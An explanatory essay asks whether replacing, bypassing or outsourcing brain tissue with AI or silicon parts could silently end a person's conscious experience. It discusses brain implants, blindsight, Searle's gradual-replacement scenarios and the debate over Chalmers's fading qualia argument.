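# The risk of losing consciousness by replacing brain function with AI components

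## Replacing, bypassing and outsourcing parts of the brain

Some technologists and philosophers propose that people join their brains to artificial intelligence (AI). The proposals range from implants, through the gradual replacement of brain tissue with electronic parts, to moving a whole mind onto a computer. They share the risk that electronic parts might do everything the tissue did, so that the person goes on talking, working and recognising friends, while their conscious experience shrinks or stops. Whether that could happen depends on what makes a brain conscious, and neither philosophers nor neuroscientists agree on that. A separate worry is that the person might stay fully conscious while the attached AI makes the decisions.

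Supporters of the change give different reasons for it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, expects it to enlarge the mind. He predicts that around 2045 nanotechnology will connect brains to layers of virtual neurons on remote computers, with millions of times the computing power that biology gave us. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has a defensive reason. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, and that the same could happen to humans. He said in 2018 that Neuralink's ultimate goal is a "long-term symbiosis" with AI. He sees medical implants as a step toward that goal, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019).

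Faster communication with machines may not be enough to keep up with them. Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, point out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, some ten million times slower than a microprocessor runs. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, concluded that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Investors are already funding the early steps. Merge Labs, whose mission includes "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), raised $252 million in January 2026. Silicon Valley expects people to be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains, according to Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026).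 The philosopher Susan Schneider, who shares this expectation but dislikes it, told Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* that people may feel pressure to take implants just to stay competitive at work or in college.

### What a person could lose

In what follows, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the one having them. Someone who loses consciousness in this sense may still be upright and talking, unlike someone who faints. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, introduces this sense with examples: looking at a page, pinching the back of one's hand, silently humming a tune, and remembering what thirst feels like. Each involves an experience. Much of mental life does not. For example, when someone looks at a cup, early visual processes work out its shape from the pattern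 of light on the retina, but the person does not experience those processes.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2025) gives the examples of the pain of a bee sting, the smell of coffee and the redness of a cherry. Researchers have no agreed instrument for measuring them. Schwitzgebel thinks shared examples identify the subject well enough, and that the hard part is finding methods to study it.

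Medicine supplies a real case in which an experience goes and some of the matching ability stays. Larry Weiskrantz, Humphrey's doctoral supervisor, removed the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex, from a monkey named Helen. She seemed completely blind. But an older pathway from the eye to the midbrain was still intact, and Humphrey coaxed her into using it. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. Weiskrantz then tested a man, DB, who had lost the right half of his visual field after surgery on his left visual cortex. DB insisted that he saw nothing there. Made to guess, he correctly gave the location and shape of objects, and nobody was more surprised than he was. Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight. (Neuralink has since given the same name to a vision implant for which it is preparing the first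 tests, according to Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision*.)

Blindsight does not seem to depend on surviving visual cortex, because it also occurs in people who have had a whole hemisphere of the brain removed, according to the review *Have I Been Touched?*. It is less clear how complete the loss of experience is. Some people with this kind of blindness report a vague awareness of "something", and *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* accounts for this in its definition of visual awareness. Blindsight therefore shows that some visual ability can occur without ordinary visual sensation, but not that full, normal vision could run with no experience at all.

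### Functional organization and grain

Whether an electronic part could support experience depends on whether experience comes from a system's material or from the way its parts affect one another. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines functional organization as the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. A description of this organization lists the parts and the possible states of each, and states how each part's next state and the system's outputs depend on the inputs and the earlier states of all the parts. It does not include what the parts are made of.

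A small circuit illustrates this. It has a button, a bell and three parts, A, B and C, which are each either on or off at each time step.

- A is on if someone was pressing the button one step earlier.
- B is on if, one step earlier, A was on and C was off.
- C is on if B was on one step earlier, and the bell sounds whenever C is on.

If every part is off at the start and someone holds the button down, then from the third step the bell alternates between two steps of sound and two of silence. An electrician could build the circuit from three relays, and a plumber could build one with the same functional organization from three water tanks with float valves. The two devices are functional isomorphs if their matching parts are also in matching states at the same moment. Chalmers includes the condition about states because a person's sleeping twin might otherwise count as an isomorph, even though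 the twin does not share the waking person's experiences.

If the relays were in one closed box and a single chip programmed to ring the bell in the same rhythm were in another, someone who could only press the button and hear the bell would find that the boxes match. Opening them would show that nothing in the chip's box corresponds to A, B and C one by one. The grain of a comparison is its level of detail. For brains, it can be as coarse as outward behaviour or as fine as single neurons and the molecules inside them. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons probably suffices.

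He also holds that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same experiences, a principle he calls organizational invariance. The opposing view, substrate dependence, holds that functional organization is not enough, because consciousness requires a particular kind of material or physical process. Someone with this view can accept that silicon could do everything a neuron does for behaviour and still expect it to feel nothing.

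### Four interventions

Writers on merging with AI often switch between very different operations without saying so. Ruth, a hypothetical woman, has a healthy brain, but her eyes have failed.

Her doctors begin by adding a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads from the nervous system, writes to it, or does both. Noland Arbaugh, the Neuralink patient portrayed in Vance's *The Merge*, moves a cursor using a BCI that reads signals from electrodes in his motor cortex. Ruth's BCI writes to her visual cortex through electrodes driven by a camera. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that three blind people have received an implant of this general kind, and that its developers compare the result to seeing the world through the holes of a colander. The device stands in for Ruth's eye, and her living visual cortex still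 processes the signals. If she sees flashes of light, they are therefore no more puzzling than ordinary sight.

Some years later Ruth buys a better system that recognises objects by itself and sends its results (a cup, on the left, within reach) straight to the regions of her brain that plan movements and find words. Her visual cortex is still alive but no longer used. Ruth has outsourced the task, which means that an external or implanted AI performs it while the neural tissue stays in place. People outsource in a milder way whenever they use a notebook or a laptop. Schneider and Mandik distinguish the two cases because the contents of a notebook reach the mind through the eyes, whereas an implant could send its results directly into the brain, as one brain region does to another.

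Ruth might now see the cup, or she might be like DB and answer correctly about a cup she does not see. Theories of consciousness differ on this, even setting aside whether silicon can support consciousness. On Victor Lamme's Local Recurrence Theory, loops of activity within the early visual areas can produce visual experience on their own, so idling those areas could end Ruth's visual experience. On Global Workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain selects it for broadcast to many other processes, so a result computed outside the brain might also become conscious. Outsourcing is at least reversible while the idle cortex stays healthy, because Ruth can switch the system off and return to the earlier implant.

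If a surgeon removes the visual cortex and connects an artificial part in its place, the cortex has been replaced. Permanently silencing the tissue would also count, so a bypass becomes a replacement once the bypassed tissue can no longer do its job. The new part might copy the cortex neuron by neuron, or it might be an AI that produces the same outputs in a quite different way, like the chip in the second box. "The visual cortex was replaced" would describe both cases, but an argument about one may not apply to the other.

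Uploading goes furthest, because it moves a person's whole psychology onto a computer. In the version Schneider and Mandik describe, a machine scans the brain, probably destroying it, and engineers use the scan to build a software model so precise that it thinks and behaves as the brain did. Uploading can also be gradual. Schneider imagines a shop that sells a package called "Merge", which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. A customer could begin with something like Ruth's first implant and end as a program without taking any single step that looked like a decision to give up the brain.

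### Five bad outcomes

The table lists failures in which the technology seems to work. It omits obvious failures, such as an infection or a broken wire, which could happen with any of these interventions.

| Outcome | Who or what is there afterwards | Is it a loss of consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of experience | A nonconscious duplicate, which behaves as a conscious person would and has no experience | Yes |
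| Partial loss | The person, without some kinds of experience | Yes, in part |
| Altered experience | The person, with experiences of a different quality | No |
| Conscious successor | Someone who has experiences and is not the original person | No, although the original person is gone |
| Conscious person without control | A passenger, who has experiences while an attached AI makes the decisions | No |

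Schneider and Mandik find it horrifying to imagine total loss of consciousness on a large scale, where humans upload, the uploads feel nothing, and only nonhuman animals are left to experience grief or the colours of a sunrise. Philosophers often call a nonconscious duplicate a "zombie". Partial loss is the more immediate danger for Ruth. With an artificial visual cortex, she might still taste coffee, feel pain and describe paintings accurately, but have no visual experience.

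Altered experience is harder to classify. Suppose red things now give Ruth the kind of experience that blue things used to give her, and she sorts and names colours exactly as before. She might have reason to mind, but she has not lost any consciousness. If her colours had dimmed instead, with many shades merging into one, she would have lost some of her experience, and the case would count as partial loss.

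The conscious successor raises a question of personal identity, which concerns what makes someone the same person over time. Schneider and Mandik cite Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who is dying of a brain tumour, has his brain copied by a process that leaves it intact. He wakes up on the operating table in the same dying body, no better off even though the copy may be as conscious as anyone. Schneider believes that replacing too much of a brain with microchips could end the person's existence. She calls this danger "brain drain" and distinguishes it from the danger that chips cannot support experience.

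Kurzweil's writings show how easily the question of whether a person survives can be confused with whether they remain conscious. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he describes a person as a pattern that persists while its material flows through it, like a river, and he regards artificial parts as another case of the natural turnover of cells. He is much less sure in *Who am I + What am I*. There he reasons that gradual replacement ends with a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it means "the end of me" even though the pattern survives. But biology also replaces his material all the time, and he leaves the puzzle open. Either way, the comparison with natural turnover is relevant to identity but does little to settle whether consciousness survives. The body replaces living cells with more living cells, and the worry about silicon is that it is a different kind of thing. If a person is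 a pattern, Ruth could survive in a machine but have no experiences.

A passenger has the opposite problem. She is still conscious and still the same person, but the AI now makes choices that she used to make. Many people would call that a catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that merging destroys consciousness, and proving that silicon can feel wouldn't address it.

### Why an observer could not see the loss

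Suppose that Ruth's artificial cortex returns exactly the signals that her own would have returned but supports no visual experience. When she looks at a cherry, the regions that produce her speech receive the same signals as before, so she says that the cherry is deep red. DB's loss was discovered only because it changed what he said, but Ruth's loss does not change what she says. Schwitzgebel concludes more generally that the causes of such a report guarantee the same report whether or not consciousness is still present. Further questions would not help, because the same reasoning applies to every answer. It also applies to the inner processing that leads to the answers, so Ruth would not be suppressing a protest that better questions could bring out.

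Examining her body would not settle the question either. Schneider and Mandik note that people normally assume others have minds because others behave as they do and have a similar physiology. Replacement preserves the behaviour but removes some of the physiological similarity. Seeing the same behaviour, an observer who believes in organizational invariance will think this similarity never mattered, while one who believes in substrate dependence will think it was the part that did.

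All this assumes that behaviour would stay the same, which Schneider and Mandik question. They suggest that if silicon cannot support experience, a chip replacing conscious tissue might fail to send some signal that the tissue used to send. The patient would then complain or behave oddly, as people do after certain brain injuries. In that case the chip was never a full functional substitute, and Ruth's doctors would have some evidence of a problem.

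## Searle's three stories about a brain turned to silicon

In 1992 the American philosopher John Searle imagined doctors replacing a failing brain with silicon chips, piece by piece, and described three ways it could turn out for the patient. In one, the patient knows he is losing consciousness but cannot tell anyone. Other writers had already imagined replacing neurons, and one of the earliest did so to show that Searle's views about computers were absurd.

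### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the characters by shape alone. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass characters back. If the rules are good enough, his answers make sense and a Chinese speaker would take him to be fluent, but he still understands none of the writing. Searle argues that a computer running a program does the same kind of work, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he also concluded that brains do not produce consciousness solely by implementing a program.

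Critics most often reply that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese, even if the man alone does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even while out for a walk, and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

Another reply to Searle comes closer to brain replacement. It supposes that the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responded by changing the room so that the man opens valves in a huge network of water pipes, laid out like that speaker's neurons. He thought it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim has a different basis from the original one. In the original room, Searle could appeal to his knowledge that he himself did not understand Chinese. With the pipes,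 the man only helps run the machinery, and the conclusion rests on a feeling that waterworks do not understand things, which gives people who don't share that feeling little reason to agree.

Searle said in the same exchange that he had not concluded that only neurons can be conscious. In his view, an artificial system would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, meaning the power to bring about mental states as well as the right outputs. The philosopher Nicholas Agar bases a wager against uploading on the chance that Searle is right. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) illustrates the difference with a computer that simulates the inside of a volcano but does not erupt.

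Searle's view of what silicon could do is less clear. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) wrote that a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible, and that nobody yet knew otherwise. Two years later he called it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He also admitted that the features of the brain responsible for consciousness were largely unknown, so it is hard to see what he based the later claim on.

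### Early uses of neuron replacement

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, one of the first to comment on Searle's 1980 paper, imagined chips replacing more and more of a person's brain cells, each keeping the input and output of the cell it replaced. If Searle were right, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would probably keep speaking as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He meant this as an objection, since it is very odd to suppose that the words have lost their meaning if the chips do everything the cells did.

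Pylyshyn's speaker stops meaning anything by their words, and the passage does not mention experience. But Pylyshyn adds that the words would become, for the speaker, just noises that the circuits caused, which suggests that the speaker is still conscious and hears them. Twelve years later, Searle described a patient in much the same position and treated the case as a serious possibility.

Another commentator, John Haugeland, imagined a coating on a Chinese speaker's neurons that stops them from triggering one another. A tiny demon instead stimulates each neuron exactly when its neighbours would have. Haugeland thought she would still understand Chinese, even though the demon knows only English. Searle replied that her neurons still have the right causal powers and are just getting some help. Steven Savitt discussed the demon in a short comment, *Searle's demon and the brain simulator*, which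 Chalmers lists among the early discussions of neural replacement. (Chalmers dates it to 1980, but the record in Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* gives 1982.) Cuda's *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985), also on Chalmers's list, opposed the view that a mind requires neurons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this line of thought to the Chinese Room in a thought experiment. A disease is destroying the neurons of a man named Otto. Surgeons install a remotely controlled artificial neuron beside each one that fails, and unknown to Otto, Searle controls them from his room. When signals reach an artificial neuron, a light goes on. Searle looks up what to do and works some valves, and the artificial neuron releases the same chemical messengers the old one would have. Searle has no idea what Otto is thinking about, but the rest of Otto's nervous system carries on exactly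 as before, and it is hard to say when Otto would notice anything.

Hans Moravec, who directed the robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, was enthusiastic about moving a person from brain to machine, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he treated the move as something the person could live through. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) traces his confidence to the assumption that electronic neurons need only match the brain's electrical signalling, and criticizes this assumption for ignoring the brain's other states. Moravec also thought the material was unimportant to consciousness, because he considered self-representation central to it and held that a suitably programmed computer could represent itself too.

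### The three outcomes

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle says the thought experiment is familiar and that he does not know who used it first. In his version, a patient is slowly going blind because his brain is deteriorating. Doctors implant silicon chips in his visual cortex, and his sight returns. The deterioration continues, and the doctors keep adding chips until they have replaced his whole brain with silicon.

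In one story, the patient's mental life continues just as before. The chips produce mental states as well as behaviour, and those states still play their usual causal role between sensory input and behaviour. Searle considered this outcome empirically absurd, but insisted that nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone.

In another of the stories, the patient's experience shrinks while his behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, out of his control, report a red object. In the end he has no experience left, and nobody else has noticed. The chips have reproduced only some of the brain's input-output functions. Searle suggests roughly how this might happen. Consciousness may depend on particular regions, such as the reticular formation in the brainstem, and those regions could decay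 while the chips kept up the inputs and outputs of the whole nervous system without them.

The chips might instead preserve his thoughts and experiences but leave him less and less able to act on them, until he is completely paralysed. The chips keep his heart and lungs going. He hears the doctors pronounce him brain dead and talk of unplugging the system, but he cannot object. Searle points out that the same thing could happen without silicon, if the motor nerves were cut. He cites Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that in severe cases leaves people paralysed and fully conscious.

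Searle was arguing against the belief that consciousness and outward behaviour are connected by logic or by definition. He thought most of his opponents accepted that brains cause consciousness. But a brain's capacity to cause consciousness is distinct from its capacity to move the body, so a system could in principle have either without the other. The story of the man whose experience shrinks illustrates that behaviour is not sufficient for a mind, and the story of the paralysed man illustrates that it is not necessary. Searle still believed that consciousness helps to cause behaviour in ordinary life.

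Searle supports the point with a story about factory robots. Engineers build robots with a low level of consciousness because these do finer work than unconscious ones, and then find that the robots are miserable. So the engineers design an unconscious replacement that makes all the same discriminations, and let the unhappy robots retire. Searle finds nothing incoherent in this. Most people would probably agree, but the replacement only has to match the old robot's inputs and outputs. Its internal workings can be entirely different, so the story is a poor guide to what happens when chips copy a brain neuron by neuron.

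The evidence for Searle's two lessons is very uneven. Some real patients are conscious but cannot move. No known patient behaves normally in every respect while experiencing nothing, and blindsight is far from such a case. Searle supports the shrinking of experience by saying that a person can imagine it from the inside, and he claims only that it is logically possible. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* therefore wrongly reports that he maintained experience would gradually vanish. Chalmers accepts that a silicon copy without experience may be logically possible. He asks whether the laws of nature allow one, which a patient deciding on the operation would also want to know.

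### Where the thought "I am going blind" would have to be

In the story of shrinking experience, the patient is amazed, wants to cry out, and believes that he can't see. Chalmers objects that something in the patient has to underlie these new thoughts.

Suppose that half of a man's brain is now silicon, and that each chip does exactly what its neuron did, taking in and sending out the same signals at the same moments. An untouched copy of him is looking at the same red object. Every surviving neuron in the half-silicon man receives the same signals as its counterpart in the copy, so it fires whenever its counterpart fires. Yet in Searle's story the half-silicon man is thinking that he is going blind, while the copy is calmly thinking that he sees something red.

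The surviving neurons can't be the basis of that thought, because their activity is only part of the activity that accompanies calm in the other man. The chips do only what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle would surely deny that the silicon had begun to think for itself. The signals between neurons and chips are also the same. As Chalmers puts it, there is "no room in the system" for any new belief to form.

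The objection assumes that a belief must make some difference to how a system functions, even if it never affects behaviour. Someone who thinks that beliefs belong to an immaterial soul could reject this. For everyone else it is a modest assumption, and it also helps to explain why Searle's story is so easy to imagine. He tells readers to picture it from the first-person point of view, so they imagine a clear-headed observer noticing his own sight go dark, without asking which neurons that observer is using.

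Searle could still say that the patient is horrified if he accepted that the same firing in the same neurons can carry quite different thoughts, depending on what the neighbouring parts are made of. He might not have minded this at first, since he wrote that functional role is irrelevant to the existence of conscious states, and the two men do differ physically. But while it is fairly easy to see how losing tissue could take an experience away, it is much harder to see how it could give the patient a new and accurate belief about his own condition when every remaining neuron does what it would have done anyway. Chalmers says that laws linking thoughts to matter in this way would be arbitrary and capricious. They would fit especially poorly with Searle's view that thoughts are ordinary biological products of the brain.

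Searle could instead drop the assumption that the chips copy the neurons one for one. His wording allows this, since he says only that they duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system. A device might run the patient's speech and limbs and cut the remaining brain tissue off from both. That tissue could still be conscious, and horrified at what its own mouth was saying, much as a person might lose control to a real implant. This version is coherent, but the surviving neurons would no longer fire as they used to. The man would therefore not be a functional isomorph of his former self, and his fate would not be evidence against organizational invariance. Recordings from the living tissue might also reveal that something was wrong. Chalmers rejects the paralysis story on similar grounds, because chips that leave a man unable to move have not preserved his functional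 organization.

The last option is to keep the shrinking experience but drop the patient's horror from the story. The patient then still believes that he sees a bright red object and says so sincerely, but he is mistaken. This requires no neuron to do anything new, so the lack of room for new beliefs is no objection to it, and Chalmers needs a different argument to rule it out.

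## The fading qualia argument

What Chalmers calls the fading qualia argument targets the case of a patient who sincerely but wrongly believes that he still sees bright red. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) considers it perhaps the strongest argument for the view that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, but he also proposes a way to resist it.

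### A claim about the laws of nature

Chalmers uses the argument to defend organizational invariance, the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has exactly the same experiences. He proposes this as a law of nature, not a logical truth, so a coherent description of a silicon copy without experience doesn't refute it, just as a coherent description of a world without relativity doesn't refute relativity.

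He gives two reasons why his argument could not prove anything stronger. The outcomes he rejects as implausible still seem to make sense, so logic alone does not exclude them. And the argument starts from the fact that human brains produce experience, which people know from having experiences and could not have deduced. People with different views of consciousness can therefore accept the principle, including physicalists, who think experience is itself physical, and property dualists, who think it is an extra feature of the world that accompanies certain physical processes.

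The dispute over silicon minds tends to end in a clash of intuitions. Opponents imagine the whole population of China organised to do what the parts of a brain do, and find it bizarre that a group mind could result. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could produce experience, yet they do. To get past this clash, he tries to show that denying the principle has a consequence its opponents would also find hard to accept. He doesn't call the result a proof, but compares it to Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for even though it doesn't decide between them.

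### The steps

The argument starts by assuming what Chalmers wants to reject.

1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow a silicon functional isomorph of a conscious person that has no experience at all. Call it Robot.
2. Then there could be a series of systems running from the person to Robot, in which each system differs from the one before by a very small replacement and all of them have the same functional organization.
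3. The person has rich experience and Robot has none, so somewhere along the series experience either stops suddenly or fades gradually.
4. It is implausible that experience stops suddenly, because the replacement of a single neuron would then wipe out a whole field of experience.
5. If experience fades gradually, some system in the middle is conscious, rational and functioning normally, and is badly wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
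6. It is implausible that there could be such a system.
7. So it is implausible that Robot has no experience.

The series begins by replacing one neuron with a chip. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical output, so the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals the original neuron would have sent. In the next system, chips replace two adjacent neurons and can communicate digitally, without converters between them. As the groups of chips grow, biochemistry remains only at their edges, and in the end it plays no essential role anywhere. If glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, contribute to its functional organization, chips replace them too.

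The argument is not specific to silicon. Chalmers also imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the same job. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one person does everything, as in Searle's Chinese Room. Chalmers accepts that this system would also have experiences, provided that the marks on paper preserve the brain's causal organization. He would not expect the person handling the records to share those experiences. Readers who find this conclusion absurd have a reason to examine the argument's premises more closely.

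### Joe at the basketball game

The person at the start of the series is at a basketball game. Fans are shouting, the players wear bright red and yellow, and he has a throbbing headache. About halfway along the series is a system that Chalmers calls Joe, who is at the same game and receives the same sensory input. Joe sees pale pink where the original man sees bright red, and many shades that look different to the original man look the same to Joe. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as only a slight twinge.

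The pink is only an example, and Joe's colours might instead have darkened almost to black. But they must lose their brightness before they vanish, and he must lose the finer distinctions between them. If everything stayed at full strength until the last moment, the loss would be sudden. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that pale pink is naturally understood as a different experience from bright red, not a lesser one, but he does not pursue this point.

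Joe is a functional isomorph of the original man, so he says whatever the original man would say. He exclaims at the vivid uniforms and may even complain about the noise. If asked, he claims to see many subtly different reds. If having a belief is a matter of how a system functions, he believes all of this. Chalmers describes him as "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience". Concentrating harder would not help him, because his brain would go through the same steps as the original man's and he would reach the same conclusions.

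When experience fades in ordinary life, the person's functioning changes too. Someone falling asleep does not believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences, unless he has started to dream. A dog presumably has a poorer experience of colour than a person, and its visual system also distinguishes fewer colours. Joe's visual system, however, still distinguishes wavelengths that look alike to him, so he could sort the red uniforms by shade as accurately as before.

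Robot makes all the same false statements as Joe, but Chalmers finds this less strange in Robot's case, because in a sense there is nobody in Robot to be wrong. Joe is wrong despite being conscious and reasonable.

### Why the argument is not a simple slippery slope

Philosophers agree that something is wrong with sorites arguments, which reach a conclusion by repeating a small step many times. For example, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. The parallel argument about brains would be that the original man is conscious, that replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, and that Robot must therefore be conscious.

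Chalmers allows, at least for the sake of argument, that experience might fade gradually to nothing, as a heap does when grains are removed. Mogensen notes that this seems to allow a single chip to end the last faint trace of experience. Chalmers objects to gradual fading because a system partway through it would be a rational person who is wrong about every colour, sound and pain he has. Such a person would be strange in a way that a half-sized heap is not. An opponent therefore can't answer the argument just by saying that consciousness comes in degrees.

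### Whether normal introspection would protect Joe

The case against gradual fading depends on the premise that nobody who is conscious, rational and functioning normally could be as wrong about their own experience as Joe. Chalmers supports this mainly with familiar cases, in which people who are not distracted or irrational can generally judge their own experiences correctly. If Joe were possible, consciousness and thought could be radically disconnected.

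Schwitzgebel has long argued that introspection, a person's examination of their own experience, is highly unreliable even for current experiences. For example, people disagree about whether they feel their shoes all day or only when they think about them. Unless their inner lives differ greatly, many of them are wrong. But such errors are a fairly mild problem for the premise, because they concern experience at the edge of attention, whereas Joe is wrong about a headache and about colours he is staring at. In this argument, Schwitzgebel claims that even if introspection works very well in normal people, nobody who doubts that silicon can support consciousness should expect it to work in Joe.

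This is because the same causes produce the same reports with or without the experience, which would also keep Ruth's loss hidden from an observer. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a deliberately crude picture of the brain. Suppose that a single introspection module forms judgements about visual experience by sending a query to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and reading the signal that comes back. Chips then replace the occipital lobe, and the red experience stops. The module is still living tissue, and when it sends its query, the chips return the same signal the living lobe would have returned, because engineers built them to do so. The module therefore falsely judges that there is a red experience, even though it is working exactly as it always did.

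Real introspection is more complicated than this, but the processes that lead to a person's judgement would still receive the same signals as before, so the mistake would still be likely. It would not require anyone to design the chips to deceive. Schwitzgebel (2022), in an earlier post also titled *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the mistake a "straightforward engineering consequence" of copying what neurons take in and send out.

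This removes much of the support for the premise. The evidence that people judge their experiences correctly comes entirely from people whose brains were made entirely of living tissue. If substrate dependence is true, introspection worked in those people because the same neurons that produced their experiences also sent the signals about them. Chips might send the signals without producing the experiences. Someone who believes in substrate dependence can therefore accept everything known about normal introspection and still expect Joe to be wrong about his experiences.

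Mogensen thinks neuroscience also gives some reason to doubt the premise. If a local theory of consciousness such as Lamme's is right, a person's visual experience and their judgement about it might depend on largely separate brain activity, so a mismatch between them would be less surprising.

### Whose doubts the argument could remove

Schwitzgebel also objects that the argument won't persuade the people who need it. Only people who distrust Robot when it announces that it is conscious need the argument, and they distrust it because they suspect that silicon is the wrong material. But to be persuaded, they would have to assume that Joe can judge his own experience correctly. Schwitzgebel and David Billy Udell first raised this objection against Susan Schneider's proposed test for brain chips, and Schwitzgebel adapted it to fading qualia in 2022.

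The system just before Robot in the series differs from it by a single neuron, so anyone who distrusts Robot will distrust that system too, and could carry the distrust back along the series toward Joe. They could also start by trusting the original man and carry that trust forward. Schwitzgebel finds no obvious reason to prefer one direction, so people who were undecided about Robot should remain undecided.

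The fading qualia argument remains open to doubt even if genuine introspection cannot be mistaken. Some philosophers hold that it cannot, because a process that gets the experience wrong does not count as introspection. Doubters would then ask whether Joe is introspecting at all, or only producing the kind of statements that Robot produces.

A defender of the argument could answer that distrust of Robot does not automatically carry over to Joe. The doubters themselves suppose that Joe is conscious, and it is reasonable to expect more self-knowledge from a conscious being than from one that is not. However, Joe's remaining experience could correct his judgements only by affecting them, and every part of his brain already does what it would have done if nothing had faded. The audience objection is therefore not decisive on its own, but it is hard to answer when combined with the example of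 the introspection module.

### Whether Joe is in working order

In his book *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), the philosopher Ned Block challenges the description of Joe as healthy. Chalmers writes that Joe suffers from "no functional pathology" because Joe is a functional isomorph of a healthy man. As Mogensen reports the objection, the processes Joe uses to judge his own experience are misfiring completely, which most people would naturally call a pathology. Chalmers can deny this only by defining pathology in terms of functional organization. Block replies that this definition begs the question, because the dispute is over whether anything besides functional organization matters.

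Suppose someone removes a car's petrol tank, powers the engine another way, and installs a device that sends the fuel gauge the signals a full tank would send. The needle and wiring still work. A mechanic who examines only the gauge will find nothing wrong with it, but one who wants it to show how much petrol is in the car will say it has failed. Chalmers judges Joe by the first mechanic's standard, and Block uses the second's. Both are reasonable ways to talk, but the healthy people whose introspection we know to be reliable meet both standards, while Joe meets only the first.

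Mogensen agrees that the argument's assumptions about introspection need to be stated more clearly and supported better. He still finds something bizarre about Joe, and he would not be surprised if somebody repaired the argument. A successful repair would have to explain why judgements about experience still match the experience when the material changes, without assuming that the material is irrelevant.

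### Anton's syndrome

Some patients seem to be badly mistaken about their own experience. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual areas of the brain leaves people blind, but they deny it. They may describe a room they cannot see, or blame the lighting when they walk into furniture. Chalmers calls such cases blindness denial and accepts that these people believe they are having visual experiences when they probably have none.

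Chalmers replies that these people are not fully rational. Their way of forming beliefs has broken down, and people in that condition might believe anything, even that they are Napoleon. By contrast, Joe converses sensibly, reasons soundly, and does not make up stories to explain away his mistakes. Chalmers therefore narrows his premise to the claim that no rational being with unimpaired cognitive mechanisms can be massively mistaken about its experience.

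The reply does stop Anton's syndrome from being a direct counterexample. The patients' errors show in their behavior, and the patients keep their belief despite evidence that is plain to everyone around them. Joe functions perfectly, so he describes the uniforms correctly and has no such evidence to ignore. If he asked his friends or took an eye test, the results would all support his belief.

But the syndrome also suggests that a brain can stop producing visual experience and still produce the belief that it is there. (This is not certain. Some patients might mistake vivid mental images for sight, in which case they would be right that they are having visual experiences but wrong about the source.) If the belief can outlast the experience in a damaged brain, Chalmers has to show that this cannot happen in a brain that functions normally, and the patients' irrationality does not show that.

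Joe's rationality may not protect him from error as much as it seems to, because good reasoning does not correct a false starting point when all the available evidence agrees with it. A rational driver of the altered car would believe that the tank was full. To exclude Joe, Chalmers needs both sound reasoning and signals that reliably guide Joe about his experience. Block and Schwitzgebel dispute whether the signals would still be reliable after replacement.

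### The cost of accepting Joe

Chalmers allows that an opponent can accept that someone like Joe is possible, but he considers this a major concession. It may be a smaller one for someone who already believes in substrate dependence, because they have already accepted that Robot could be wrong about all its experiences while every part of it worked perfectly. Joe is stranger because he is conscious, but the same explanation covers his mistakes.

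It would still be simpler if everyone in the series were conscious and right about it. Schwitzgebel agrees that this would be more elegant, but he adds that the people the argument is meant to persuade already suspect that nature is not so elegant here. The argument gives an undecided person some reason to lean toward organizational invariance, but not enough to make the loss of consciousness a remote possibility.

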